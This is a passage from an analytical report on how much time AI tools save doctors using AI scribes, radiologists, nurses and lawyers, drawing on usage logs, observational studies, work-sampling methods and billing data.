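| UCSF | 310 | Same doctors before adoption | 58.7% | 39 minutes per 8 scheduled hours (22%) |

Logs could overstate the time a scribe saves. A scribe shifts some of a doctor's documentation time from typing, which logs capture well, to reading drafts, which they may count as inactivity. Direct observation avoids this problem. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), five trained observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians at a Singapore hospital, with and without a scribe. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe, or 15 per cent. The sample is small, but a saving of that size suggests that unrecorded reading does not account for most of the logged saving.

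### The forecast against the result

The adopters at the five systems worked in the EHR for 3.53 hours outside scheduled appointments for every eight hours scheduled. If they also worked through the scheduled hours, their total was at least 11.5 hours, and documentation took up at most 2.68 / 11.53, or 23 per cent of it. This happens to be the same share that observers found in the VHA sessions, so the forecast is again a saving of 11.5 per cent of hours if everyone uses a scribe and it halves the time. The measured saving was much smaller:

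16 minutes / (11.53 × 60 minutes) = 2.3 per cent of hours

Measured against eight scheduled hours, the forecast is 80 minutes and the result is 16. The scribes saved a fifth of the predicted time.

Predicting the saving from measured use instead of full adoption shows how much of the gap comes from doctors not switching the scribe on. If doctors use it in 29.5 per cent of visits and it halves documentation time in each, total documentation time should fall by about 15 per cent. The last column of the table divides the measured saving by the share of visits in which doctors used the scribe, assuming that it makes no difference to the other visits.

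| Setting | Visits with a scribe | Expected saving if each note takes half the time | Measured saving | Implied saving per visit with a scribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | 29.5% | 15% | 9.5% | 32% |
| UCLA, DAX | 33.5% | 17% | 1.7% | 5% |
| UCSF | 58.7% | 29% | 22% | 38% |
| Singapore | 100% of scribe sessions | 50% | 15% | 15% |

For Nabla, low use accounts for most of the shortfall. It lowers the expected saving from 50 to 15 per cent, and the remaining five or six points arise because the scribe saved less than 50 per cent of the time when it was used. In Singapore, low use explains none of the shortfall.

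These implied savings are rough. The margin of error around Nabla's 9.5 per cent runs from 1.8 to 17.2 per cent, so its implied saving per visit could be from 6 to 58 per cent. The UCSF figure probably includes improvements that would have happened without a scribe. When the same study compared weeks of heavier and lighter use, documentation time was half a minute lower per scheduled hour for every additional 10 per cent of visits with a scribe. At that rate, going from no use to full use would save about five minutes an hour, or 23 per cent of the original 22.2 minutes.

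All the central estimates are below 50 per cent, so with these tools documentation would have failed the rubric's test even if it had been treated as a separate task. The very low 2026 score for pediatricians therefore looks more reasonable by the rubric's criteria.

### Why doctors saved less than half

The choice to use an AI scribe lies mostly with clinicians, and their use varies widely. Fewer than 10 per cent of patients declined the scribe at UCLA, and only 22 did in the UW Health trial. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes an academic emergency department where doctors used a scribe in 11.2 per cent of eligible visits, and the top tenth of users accounted for 70.5 per cent of those. Use was concentrated among less urgent cases and visits without an interpreter.

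Rotenstein and colleagues report that only about 32 per cent of adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits. That figure counts the 452 adopters with no usage data as lighter users. Among adopters with usage data, the share was 43 per cent. The heavier users saved 27.3 minutes per eight scheduled hours, against 9.8 minutes for the other adopters. Heavier use may not fully explain the difference, because these clinicians also started with more documentation. Still, they saved only about 16 per cent of their original documentation time.

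Time spent checking the draft limits the saving in any single visit. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported that notes from both scribes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. Suppose checking and correcting the draft takes three minutes. A doctor who would otherwise spend six minutes writing the note saves half the time, while a colleague who needs only three minutes, using templates and shortcuts, saves nothing. The UCSF data fit this pattern, since the doctors who had been slowest at documentation gained the most from the scribe.

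Note length may also affect the time saved, because a longer draft takes longer to check. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study that found both changes. However, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that emergency doctors at Stanford wrote notes about 690 characters shorter with a scribe.

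Time savings also vary by specialty. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology*, a study of doctors who treat children with cancer and blood disorders, found that few clinicians took up the scribe and that the savings came mainly in shorter visits. Across the five US systems, primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes per eight scheduled hours, while surgical specialists saved 7.0. Rotenstein described the primary care saving to TechTarget as "actually a big deal". It may well be for a clinician who finishes notes at home, but it is about 15 per cent of primary care clinicians' documentation time.

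### Savings that doctors feel

Doctors usually believe that AI scribes save them time. In the UCSF survey, 86.5 per cent said that the tool had reduced their documentation time, but their answers were not significantly associated with the change in their logged time. The researchers' model predicts that 31 per cent of doctors whose logged time had not changed would say it had fallen significantly, and that only 43 per cent of those who saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour would say so.

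A pilot in a single medical group found a similar mismatch. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that most clinicians said they saved hours a week, but logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day in note-writing, or just over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures are not fully comparable because the survey asked about EHR work outside clinic hours and covered everyone in the pilot, while the log analysis covered only the heavier users. Including the lighter users would probably have lowered the logged average.

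One explanation is that scribes make the work less tiring without making it much shorter. Doctors who no longer have to remember the conversation until evening may feel that they have saved time. In the UCLA trial, scores on a survey of burnout and working conditions improved about as much for DAX users, who saved no measurable time, as for Nabla users. This benefit is a good reason for a clinic to buy the software, but it means that surveys are a poor way to measure how many hours AI has freed up. Researchers have found a comparable gap between perceived and recorded speed among programmers.

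### Where the minutes went

Clinicians could use the saved time to see more patients, have longer conversations, do other desk work or work less in the evening. The studies found some evidence of each, though no health system in the largest study required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe.

Adopters at the five systems delivered 0.49 more visits a week (1.7 per cent). Suppose a clinician has 16 scheduled hours a week and visits last half an hour. The scribe would save 32 minutes of documentation a week, and the extra half a visit would take up about 15 of them. Estimated revenue rose by about $167 a month per clinician, some of which may come from better-documented visits qualifying for higher payment codes. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, a controlled study of one health system, found no change in the number or length of appointments,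 although time in notes fell by 15.9 per cent.

Some of the time saved on notes may go to other work in the EHR. In the five-system study, documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes but total EHR time fell by only 13.4. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent the difference on messages, test results and older records, but they did not measure this, and the 2.6-minute gap is within the margin of error. In the single-system study, by contrast, total EHR time fell more (2.4 minutes per appointment) than time on notes (1.8 minutes).

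After-hours work fell only slightly, if at all. Across the five systems, EHR work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes per eight scheduled hours, which is not statistically significant. The UW Health trial initially showed a significant fall, but it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded the most extreme 3 per cent of observations. Emergency doctors at Stanford spent 72.6 seconds less on documentation per patient during the shift and 9.1 seconds more after it.

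Observers in Singapore provide the clearest account of what happens during a visit. Consultations with an AI scribe were not significantly shorter, and neither was the total time per patient, including preparation and paperwork, so the clinic gets no additional appointments. But clinicians kept eye contact for 77 per cent of the consultation, up from 70 per cent.

These findings don't suggest that there will be fewer doctors. Even if every clinician could deliver 1.7 per cent more visits and demand stayed the same, 1,000 clinicians would have spare capacity equal to about 17 posts, and clinics with waiting lists would use it to see waiting patients.

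### Whether later tools will save more

These trials may well understate how much time scribes will eventually save. The UCLA trial lasted two months in late 2024, and the best estimates in the five-system study cover only the first five months after adoption. Doctors may need longer to trust the drafts. The UCSF researchers expect editing time to fall as the tools make fewer errors, and language models have improved a lot since 2024. The software can change even during a trial because, as Afshar and Baumann point out, the vendor controls it and may update it without notice.

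Use can rise. After the trial, UW Health extended its scribe to 556 clinicians, who use it for 64.2 per cent of the notes where it is applicable, about twice the rate in the UCLA trial. Even with no improvement in the software, if doctors used a scribe in every visit and it saved the 32 per cent implied by the Nabla result, the total saving would be 0.23 × 0.32, or about 7 per cent of hours. That is three times the saving in the five-system study.

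Some recent results look larger. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports that after-hours EHR time there fell by up to 16.6 per cent. The 39 per cent in the title is weaker evidence of saved labour, because the time until a doctor closes a chart includes hours when nobody is working on it. Both figures are upper limits rather than averages. The study that Wong summarised in November 2026 again found only a modest reduction in documentation time.

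Better drafts will probably raise the time saved well above 2.3 per cent of hours, but someone will still have to read them. An AI scribe that removed all documentation time would save at most 23 per cent of hours, and doctors would have to sign notes without reading them.

### Human scribes and transcriptionists

Before AI scribes, some doctors had other people write their notes. A human scribe listens to the consultation, in person or remotely, and writes the note as it happens. A medical transcriptionist types reports the doctor has dictated. At UCSF, about 15 per cent of office-based doctors had a human scribe, mainly those who saw the most patients.

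AI note-taking software can replace most of a human scribe's job. At UW Health, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 as the AI scribe spread. Costs fell by $4.4 million, and the health system is using the savings to help pay for the AI. These figures count clinicians rather than scribes, so they don't show how many scribes lost work or whether their employer moved them to other clients. But they are much stronger evidence of substitution than anything in the doctors' logs.

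Replacing a human scribe with an AI one can leave the doctor with more to do. The emergency medicine review cites a pilot by Morey and colleagues in which doctors spent 4.3 minutes in each adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Over 20 patients, the difference is 50 minutes. A hospital that switches saves the scribe's pay but uses more of the doctor's time, because part of the checking moves from the scribe to the doctor. Trials that compare AI with doctors' usual practice mostly measure the effect of giving help to doctors who used to write their notes alone, rather than the effect of replacing a human scribe.

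National figures on scribes are hard to separate from those on transcriptionists. O*NET lists "Medical Scribe" as a job title under *Medical Transcriptionists*. The occupation's 15 tasks include transcribing dictation, correcting reports and answering telephones, but none involves accompanying a doctor during a consultation. An exposure score for the occupation would therefore be based on transcriptionists' work but applied to scribes as well.

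Employment in the combined occupation has fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 49,530 jobs in May 2020 and 48,680 in May 2022, a difference within the margin of error. Wagedex's *Medical Transcriptionist Salary*, which reproduces the bureau's data, gives 41,550 for May 2025. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this fall of about 15 per cent in three years.

The timing of the fall fits the arrival of AI scribes, but that does not show they caused it. Speech recognition software was already producing first drafts for transcriptionists to correct, and more doctors may have started dictating straight into the record. The figures also exclude remote scribes in other countries, so American employment could hold steady while hospitals cancelled contracts abroad, or fall because hospitals moved work there.

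The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will fall by 4 per cent between 2025 and 2035, a loss of about 1,900 jobs, and gives speech recognition and language processing as the reasons. That would be a sharp slowdown, since the occupation lost nearly four times as many jobs in the three years to May 2025. Unless most of that earlier fall came from causes that have now passed, the projection looks too optimistic.

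Some of the job losses are dismissals. *Artificial intelligence in the medical field*, an article in the student newspaper Old Gold and Black, describes a student who worked as an emergency-room scribe at Spartanburg Regional Hospital and learned by telephone that the job would end because of AI. The student said all the other scribes there had received the same call. The bureau also expects about 6,200 openings a year, all to replace people who leave, and a clinic with an AI scribe may not fill them.

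## Radiologists and nurses: observed hospital work

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, do much of their work at a screen. Software was already good at recognising images ten years ago, so forecasters singled them out early as a profession at risk. Nurses seem much safer, because they spend much of the day with patients and the 2023 benchmark counts tasks that need a high degree of human contact as unexposed. Observers who timed both groups at work found that radiologists spend less of the day on images than forecasters assumed, and that nurses spend a lot of it on records.

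### Hinton's 2016 forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, would outperform radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. A physician who quotes this reasoning in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

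The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was that AI would take over the diagnostic task, which fell within Hinton's expertise. The advice to stop training people also depended on how much of the job consists of that task, how many scans doctors order and who may sign the report. If the prediction had come true and these other factors had also favored replacing radiologists, the advice would have been sensible, because a radiology residency in the United States often lasts five or six years and someone who started in 2016 would have qualified just as the work disappeared.

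Hinton later narrowed the claim, explaining in 2025 that it had been purely about image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

### Fourteen radiologists in Vancouver

*The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi et al., 2013), published three years before the Toronto conference, measured how much of the job is image analysis. A trained observer followed 14 staff radiologists at one academic and two community hospitals in the Vancouver area. The observer recorded about 154 hours over 20 working days in October and November 2012, according to *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013). The shifts began at 8 am and ended between 4 and 5 pm.

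The table combines the results Yee reports with the share for image-guided procedures from Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*. Preparing a study includes choosing its protocol, the instructions for carrying out the scan.

| Activity | Share of the working day |
|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 36.4% |
| Preparing and monitoring studies | 12.7% |
| Image-guided procedures, such as biopsies | 10.9% |
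| Consulting, supervising, teaching, meetings and direct patient care | 32.9% |
| Personal time | 7.1% |

Radiologists spent almost as much time consulting, supervising and teaching as they did interpreting images. Other staff interrupted them about six times an hour, and more than 81 per cent of these interruptions directly influenced a patient's care at that moment. Dhanoa and colleagues conclude that the radiologists would be hard to replace with someone working off site.

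The 36.4 per cent is a good estimate for daytime work in those hospitals, but it does not describe every radiologist. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who cofounded the company Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. If the shift lasted ten hours, he read one every three to four minutes, which left little time for anything else. The Vancouver researchers also left out interventional radiologists, who mainly perform procedures and would have lowered the share of time spent reading.

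Later research shows how much the figure depends on the categories. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025) averaged the Vancouver results with those of a study of one neuroradiology fellow, a doctor in advanced training. On average, performing and interpreting imaging studies took 66.7 per cent of the time, nearly double the Vancouver share for interpretation. The share is higher partly because Langlotz grouped procedures with interpretation, and partly because the single fellow has the same weight as all 14 Vancouver radiologists. Talking with colleagues and patients took 11.8 per cent, and choosing protocols 5.5 per cent.

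A task list does not show which share is right. The 2023 rubric would give reading a scan half credit because the task needs a system that can handle images. Weighted by the Vancouver time share, reading would add 0.18 to a radiologist's exposure score (0.364 × 0.5), or 0.36 with full credit. An index that counts tasks equally would give reading the same weight only if more than a third of the listed tasks described it. If reading were one of 20 listed tasks, it would add 0.025 with half credit.

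### How AI changes reading time

Radiologists now have a wide choice of AI tools. Langlotz notes that more than three-quarters of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration are for radiology. Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that these systems can help detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue, and that some can write a preliminary interpretation.

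Langlotz estimated how 15 kinds of AI application would change radiologists' hours over five years. He used the O*NET database to help identify the steps of the work that AI might affect, but based the weights on observed time. For each type of scan, he multiplied the effects, so that a saving from one tool applies only to the work left by the others. The table shows the central assumptions for two common types of scan, with their product in the last row.

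| Effect of AI | Radiographs (X-rays) | CT scans |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors order fewer unnecessary scans | none | −3% |
| Software summarises the patient's history | −2% | −2% |
| AI clears normal scans without a radiologist | −40% | −3% |
| Software marks abnormalities | −5% | none |
| Software sorts scans by urgency | −1% | −1% |
| Software suggests diagnoses | −1% | −1% |
| Radiologists check extra findings | +2% | +2% |
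| Software drafts the report | −20% | −20% |
| Combined change in reading time | −55% | −26% |

The best-established uses of AI in radiology, marking abnormalities and sorting scans, save very little time because a radiologist still has to look at every image and may also have to dismiss false alarms. Nearly all the time saved comes from having AI draft reports and clear normal scans without a radiologist.

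Langlotz's model projects 33 per cent fewer hours across all of a radiologist's work, with a range of 14 to 49 per cent. Raising interpretation's share of working time from 66.7 to 80 per cent increases the projected reduction only to 35 per cent, so uncertainty about time shares matters less than uncertainty about the tools' effects, many of which Langlotz had to estimate using personal judgement. For example, the published evidence on report drafting showed a 15 per cent gain in productivity on radiographs, and Langlotz assumed 20 per cent for all scans. Chang says that Rad AI's software, which writes the conclusions of reports, saves close to an hour per shift, or about 10 per cent of a ten-hour shift, but the figure comes from the seller.

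AI can also create work. *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future* assessed how recent imaging research would affect radiologists' workload if hospitals adopted it. It found that more than 86 per cent of the studies mainly about AI would increase the workload, mostly because images would take longer to process and interpret. That assessment predates systems that draft whole reports, but it is consistent with the small savings Langlotz expects from the older tools.

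### Numbers, pay and vacancies

Hinton's ten years ended in 2026, and American radiologists are in short supply. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of radiologists had grown by about 10 per cent over the decade. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 400, up 55 per cent since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The national figure is the better guide, because a famous hospital can attract staff from elsewhere.

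Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who gives $520,000 for 2025, over 48 per cent more than in 2015. The two figures are compatible if Mousa's comes from the previous year's survey, since a 9 per cent rise to $571,000 implies pay of about $524,000 the year before. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, about a fifth of them open for more than 60 days. Hospitals are also training more radiologists, with a record 1,208 residency places in 2025.

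Some of the evidence cited against Hinton concerns a different occupation. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points to a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners and position the patients, which Hinton never said AI would do.

### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Herpfer, like Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argues that Hinton confused one task with the whole job. On this view, if AI speeds up reading, doctors spend more time on their other work. The Vancouver times support the claim that reading is only part of the job, but they do not explain why large job losses did not follow. If AI had taken over all the reading and hospitals had cut posts in proportion to the hours saved, 64 radiologists could have done the remaining work of 100, a very large job loss even though most of the work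 remained.

Rising demand better explains the growth in numbers. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the rising demand to AI tools that make scans cheaper and faster, but the trend is much older than those tools. Bruls and Kwee (2020) found in *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* that the on-call workload at a large Dutch hospital quadrupled between 2006 and 2020, as doctors ordered more CT scans and fewer X-rays. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage have also raised demand for healthcare in the United States.

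US payment rules discourage the largest single saving, which is letting AI clear normal X-rays alone. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so hospitals have little reason to take this step even if the software is accurate enough. Without it, the 55 per cent reduction for radiographs under Langlotz's assumptions shrinks to about 26 per cent. It is also unclear who would be liable for a diagnosis that AI missed, and Mousa reports that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients.

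The tools were also narrow for most of the decade. Mousa explains that most models detect a single finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a normal day's work. A company that retrains an approved model has to seek approval again. Newer systems that write preliminary interpretations have fewer of these limits, so the tools' past weakness is a poor guide to the next ten years.

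The narrow tools and the payment rule best explain why radiologists still read the images, and rising demand best explains why hospitals want more radiologists. So far AI has mostly assisted them while demand grew fast, and nobody has yet observed what happens to the profession when AI takes over most of the reading. This weakens an argument by Gans, who compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine and says that the survival of a job clearly at risk should give us more confidence that AI will not displace other workers. The argument would be convincing if AI had replaced radiologists at reading images and they had prospered anyway.

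Growth in scans may not fully offset the hours that AI saves radiologists. Langlotz expects it to more than offset the 33 per cent saving, and notes that the number of CT and other cross-sectional scans nearly doubled in the past decade. At that rate, volume would grow by about 41 per cent in five years. Offsetting the saving would take growth of 49 per cent, so total hours would fall by about 5 per cent (0.67 × 1.41 = 0.95). Hours would rise by 21 per cent with savings at the low end of Langlotz's range and fall by 28 per cent at the high end. Langlotz considers the projected savings an upper limit, since many hospitals will not adopt every tool, and the existing shortage of radiologists could absorb a small fall in hours. Job losses are therefore unlikely in the next few years, though they remain possible under the model.

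### How work sampling measures a nurse's day

Nurses move between patients, corridors and computers, which makes them expensive to follow one at a time. Researchers often use work sampling instead. Sittig, in *Work-Sampling*, traces the method to the statistician L. H. C. Tippett in 1935 and describes how to apply it in a hospital:

1. Define a set of activities, such as charting, direct care and medication. The definitions must leave no doubt about where an activity belongs, and a category for "other" catches the rest.
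2. Run a short pilot to test the categories and get a rough idea of each share.
3. Calculate how many observations the study needs.
4. Draw up a schedule of moments that covers day and night shifts, weekdays and weekends in the right proportions.
5. At each moment, record what every nurse on duty is doing. An observer can do this, or a device can prompt the nurses to record it themselves.
6. Divide the count for each activity by the total number of observations.

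If a nurse spends 30 per cent of the time charting, a random check has a 30 per cent chance of finding the nurse doing it. The standard error measures how far the result is likely to stray from the true share by chance. For a share *p* and *n* independent observations, it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a share of 30 per cent and 1,000 observations, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or 0.0145. About 95 per cent of such studies would come within 1.96 standard errors, or 2.8 percentage points, of the true share. A measured 30 per cent therefore means a true share of roughly 27 to 33 per cent.

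| Observations | Margin around a 30% share |
|---|---|
| 36 | ±15 points |
| 250 | ±5.7 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 2,100 | ±2.0 points |
| 4,000 | ±1.4 points |

Quadrupling the number of observations only halves the margin of error. Sittig works through a plan for 2,100 observations. On a ward with four nurses always on duty, an observer who checks all four every 20 minutes makes 288 observations a day and 2,016 in a week. At that pace, 1,000 observations take about 83 hours. For comparison, Westbrook, Duffield and colleagues (2011) spent 191 hours continuously observing 57 Australian nurses for *How much time do nurses have for patients?*

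The formula assumes that each observation is independent, which is rarely true on a ward. A nurse with very sick patients may do little charting all morning, so 50 checks on that nurse contain less information than one check on each of 50 nurses. *Some techniques for the analysis of work sampling data* describes methods that allow for this correlation. A common approximation is

effective observations = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

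where *m* is the number of observations per nurse and *r* is the correlation between two observations of the same nurse. Suppose the 1,000 observations come from 20 nurses, 50 from each, and *r* is only 0.05. They are then worth about 290 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2.8 to 5.3 points.

Researchers can use the same formula to find bad data. In Sittig's example, nurses spend 28.9 per cent of their time charting on a computer, based on 282 observations a day. The standard error for one day is 2.7 points, so nearly every daily result should fall within three standard errors, between 20.8 and 37.0 per cent. The result on the third day is 11.4 per cent, which is far too low to be chance. A likely explanation is that the computers were down for 16 hours.

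### Where nurses' time goes

*Exploring nurses' multitasking in clinical settings using a multimethod study* gives one of the more detailed breakdowns of nursing time. The last column shows how much of the time nurses spent on each activity overlapped with another activity.

| Activity | Share of time | Part done while multitasking |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled medication | 23.7% | 58% |
| Documentation | 21.1% | 40% |
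| Monitoring and measurement | 12.5% | 74% |
| Handover between shifts | 11.6% | 7% |
| Housekeeping | 7.4% | 20% |
| Coordinating care | 6.9% | 77% |
| Comforting or talking with patients | 4.8% | 78% |
| Treatments and procedures | 4.2% | 53% |

The share of nurses' time spent on direct care depends on how medication work is classified. Monitoring, comfort, treatments and smaller bedside activities such as taking blood add up to about 26 per cent. Including all medication work raises the total to 49 per cent, but a study may reasonably exclude time spent preparing doses in a separate room, because the nurse is not with a patient.

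Other studies fall between those two figures. Westbrook and colleagues found that nurses on two wards of a teaching hospital spent about 37 per cent of their time with patients. Ivziku, Vollero and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?*, observed nurses on medical and surgical wards in several Italian hospitals and found that direct care took about 45 per cent of their time and indirect care 24 per cent. Nurses' use of time also differs between wards in the same hospital, and van den Oetelaar, van Stel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping nurses’ activities in surgical hospital wards*, used work sampling to look for the reasons. A national average for nurses may therefore be a poor guide to any one ward.

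### Sampling against continuous observation

Both methods should agree on average if they cover the same hours and use the same categories. In practice, they can disagree about the same nurses for several reasons, and more observations will not always reduce the disagreement.

*How do we use the time?*, a time-motion study of psychiatric nurses, argues for following a nurse through the whole shift, because nurses may postpone their documentation until the end and work sampling can miss it. If a nurse documents for 100 minutes of an eight-hour shift, 40 of them in the last hour, documentation takes up 21 per cent of the shift. Sampling that stopped after seven hours would find about 60 minutes out of 420, or 14 per cent.

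Continuous observers can make the same mistake. The Australian study's 191 hours come to about 3.4 hours per nurse, much less than a full shift, so the researchers had to spread sessions over the day to capture work that happens at particular times.

Checking at regular intervals can also give misleading results. Sittig considers fixed intervals acceptable for most healthcare work because most of that work has no strong rhythm, but medication rounds and handovers happen on a schedule. If a nurse updates charts in the last five minutes of every hour, charting takes up 8 per cent of the nurse's time. An observer who always comes at half past will record zero, and one who always comes at two minutes to the hour will record 100 per cent. Checking at random times avoids this problem.

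Multitasking may cause the largest disagreement because, as with doctors, observers have to choose which of two overlapping activities to record. In the multitasking study, documentation took 21.1 per cent of the time, but nurses were also doing something else for about two-fifths of that. A second observer who sampled the same nurses and always recorded the other activity would have put documentation at less than 13 per cent.

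The results also depend on who records the work. *How do we use the time?* cites comparisons in which nurses' own reports had larger errors than observation. Sittig suggests combining the methods, starting with a short time-motion study to check the categories and results of the sample.

### A large block of paperwork in a low-exposure job

Suppose a nursing task list has 20 equally weighted tasks, and raters judge that AI could halve the time for only one of them, record keeping. If the saving needs added software, the task counts half, so the occupation's exposure score is 0.025 (0.05 × 0.5). Most readers would conclude that AI hardly affects nursing.

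When tasks are weighted by observed time, the score from documentation is about 0.11 (0.211 × 0.5), four times as high. It is still low because nearly 80 per cent of the time goes to other work. But if every nurse used the software and it did halve documentation time, a hospital with 1,000 full-time nurses would save the equivalent of about 106 posts.

Overlap with other tasks reduces that saving, as it does for doctors who type while talking to patients. If AI halves only the documentation that nurses do while doing nothing else, it saves 6.3 per cent of their hours instead of 10.6. Halving is optimistic, since AI scribes cut clinicians' documentation time by about 10 per cent in the largest comparison. The same cut would free about 2 per cent of nurses' hours. Scribes may also work less well for nurses, because much of what nurses record is measurements, which nobody needs to say aloud.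 Monitors that send readings straight to the record might save more time.

Part of a nurse's handover is a summary of what happened during the shift, which a language model could draft from the record for the nurse to check. A rater who thinks of handover as a conversation between colleagues would probably class it as unexposed. Handover takes 11.6 per cent of nurses' time, and they rarely do anything else during it, so time saved there would be free for other work.

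On a ward with four nurses, a 6.3 per cent saving frees a combined two hours per eight-hour shift, a few minutes at a time. Patients still need four people nearby when several call at once.

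## Lawyers: what billing records show

In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, Remus and Levy (2017) used law firms' invoices to estimate how many hours of legal work software could replace. The 47 per cent forecast had put paralegals at high risk and lawyers at low risk without any information on how either group spent its time.

In 2011 the New York Times reported in a headline that cheaper software was replacing armies of expensive lawyers. The software sorted documents for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant material. Remus and Levy objected that people who forecast mass job losses had not checked how much time lawyers spent on this work.

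### How lawyers bill their hours

The invoices came from Sky Analytics, a company that monitors legal bills for corporate clients, and covered 2012 to early 2015. The 2014 invoices alone totaled $2.31 billion. Lawyers label each entry with one of 114 standard task codes from the American Bar Association. Remus and Levy merged these codes into 13 categories. They interviewed computer scientists, software developers and lawyers over 18 months, and judged whether existing and near-term software would have a strong, moderate or light effect on the hours in each category.

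| Task | Firms with over 1,000 lawyers | Smaller firms | Judged effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review (for discovery) | 4.1% | 3.6% | Strong |
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | 27.0% | Moderate |
| Document drafting (contracts, wills) | 5.0% | 4.0% | Moderate |
| Case administration | 3.7% | 5.6% | Moderate |
| Due diligence (checks before a deal) | 2.0% | 3.4% | Moderate |
| Legal research | 0.5% | 0.4% | Moderate |
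| Court appearances and preparation | 13.9% | 14.5% | Light |
| Legal writing (briefs, memos) | 11.4% | 17.7% | Light |
| Advising clients | 9.3% | 3.2% | Light |
| Fact investigation | 9.2% | 9.6% | Light |
| Other communication | 8.8% | 5.0% | Light |
| Negotiation | 3.0% | 5.0% | Light |
| Document management | 0.4% | 0.7% | Light |

In the largest firms, document review took 4.1 per cent of billed hours, tasks in the moderate group took 39.7 per cent, and tasks in the light group took 56.0 per cent. Software that did all the document review would have saved these firms only about 4 per cent of their billed hours.

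Lawyers in the largest firms billed only 6 per cent of their time to document review in 2012, the year a federal judge first approved the new software for sorting documents. The share was low partly because clients had pressed firms for more than a decade to give this work to cheaper contract lawyers or send it abroad. Software probably contributed less.

### The 13 per cent estimate

Remus and Levy assumed that software would save 85 per cent of hours in the strong group, 19 per cent in the moderate group and 5 per cent in the light group. With the shares for the largest firms, the total is

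(0.041 × 0.85) + (0.397 × 0.19) + (0.560 × 0.05) = 13.8 per cent of hours

The published figure is 13 per cent. Remus and Levy say they used hours from 2014, while the shares in the table cover the whole period, which may explain the small difference. They expected firms to adopt the software over five years, so demand for lawyers' hours would fall by about 2.5 per cent a year if the amount of legal work stayed the same.

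The time shares came from billions of dollars of invoices, but the savings had a much weaker basis. The 85 per cent was a deliberately high assumption. The 19 per cent came from a bank that reorganised the work of the staff who dealt with problem cheques and gave them digital images so they could find cheques faster. The bank then needed 470 people instead of 650, a fall of 28 per cent, and Remus and Levy attributed two-thirds of that fall to the images. The 5 per cent came from a study of 42 medical practices that adopted electronic records. The forecast applies the bank figure to legal analysis and strategy, which contributes 5.4 of the 13.8 points, more than any other task, including document review.

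At about the same time, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that existing technology could automate 23 per cent of lawyers' time and 69 per cent of paralegals' time. According to a comparison of the two studies in Legal IT Insider, McKinsey took its legal activities from O*NET and had a broader view of what technology could do. McKinsey had not published its score for each activity, so we cannot tell how much of the gap between 13 and 23 per cent came from different time shares and how much from different judgements about technology.

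### After computers learned to write

Remus and Levy thought computers would struggle with legal writing. Software could already write baseball reports by putting structured data into prepared phrases, but a lawyer has to decide which facts and precedents matter, and the same case can support opposite sides. They called the use of precedent "currently impossible" to model for a computer. That was a reasonable view of the software of 2017, but language models have since made it outdated.

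*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. A later trial tested newer systems, including some that look up legal sources before answering. According to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), these systems improved both speed and quality.

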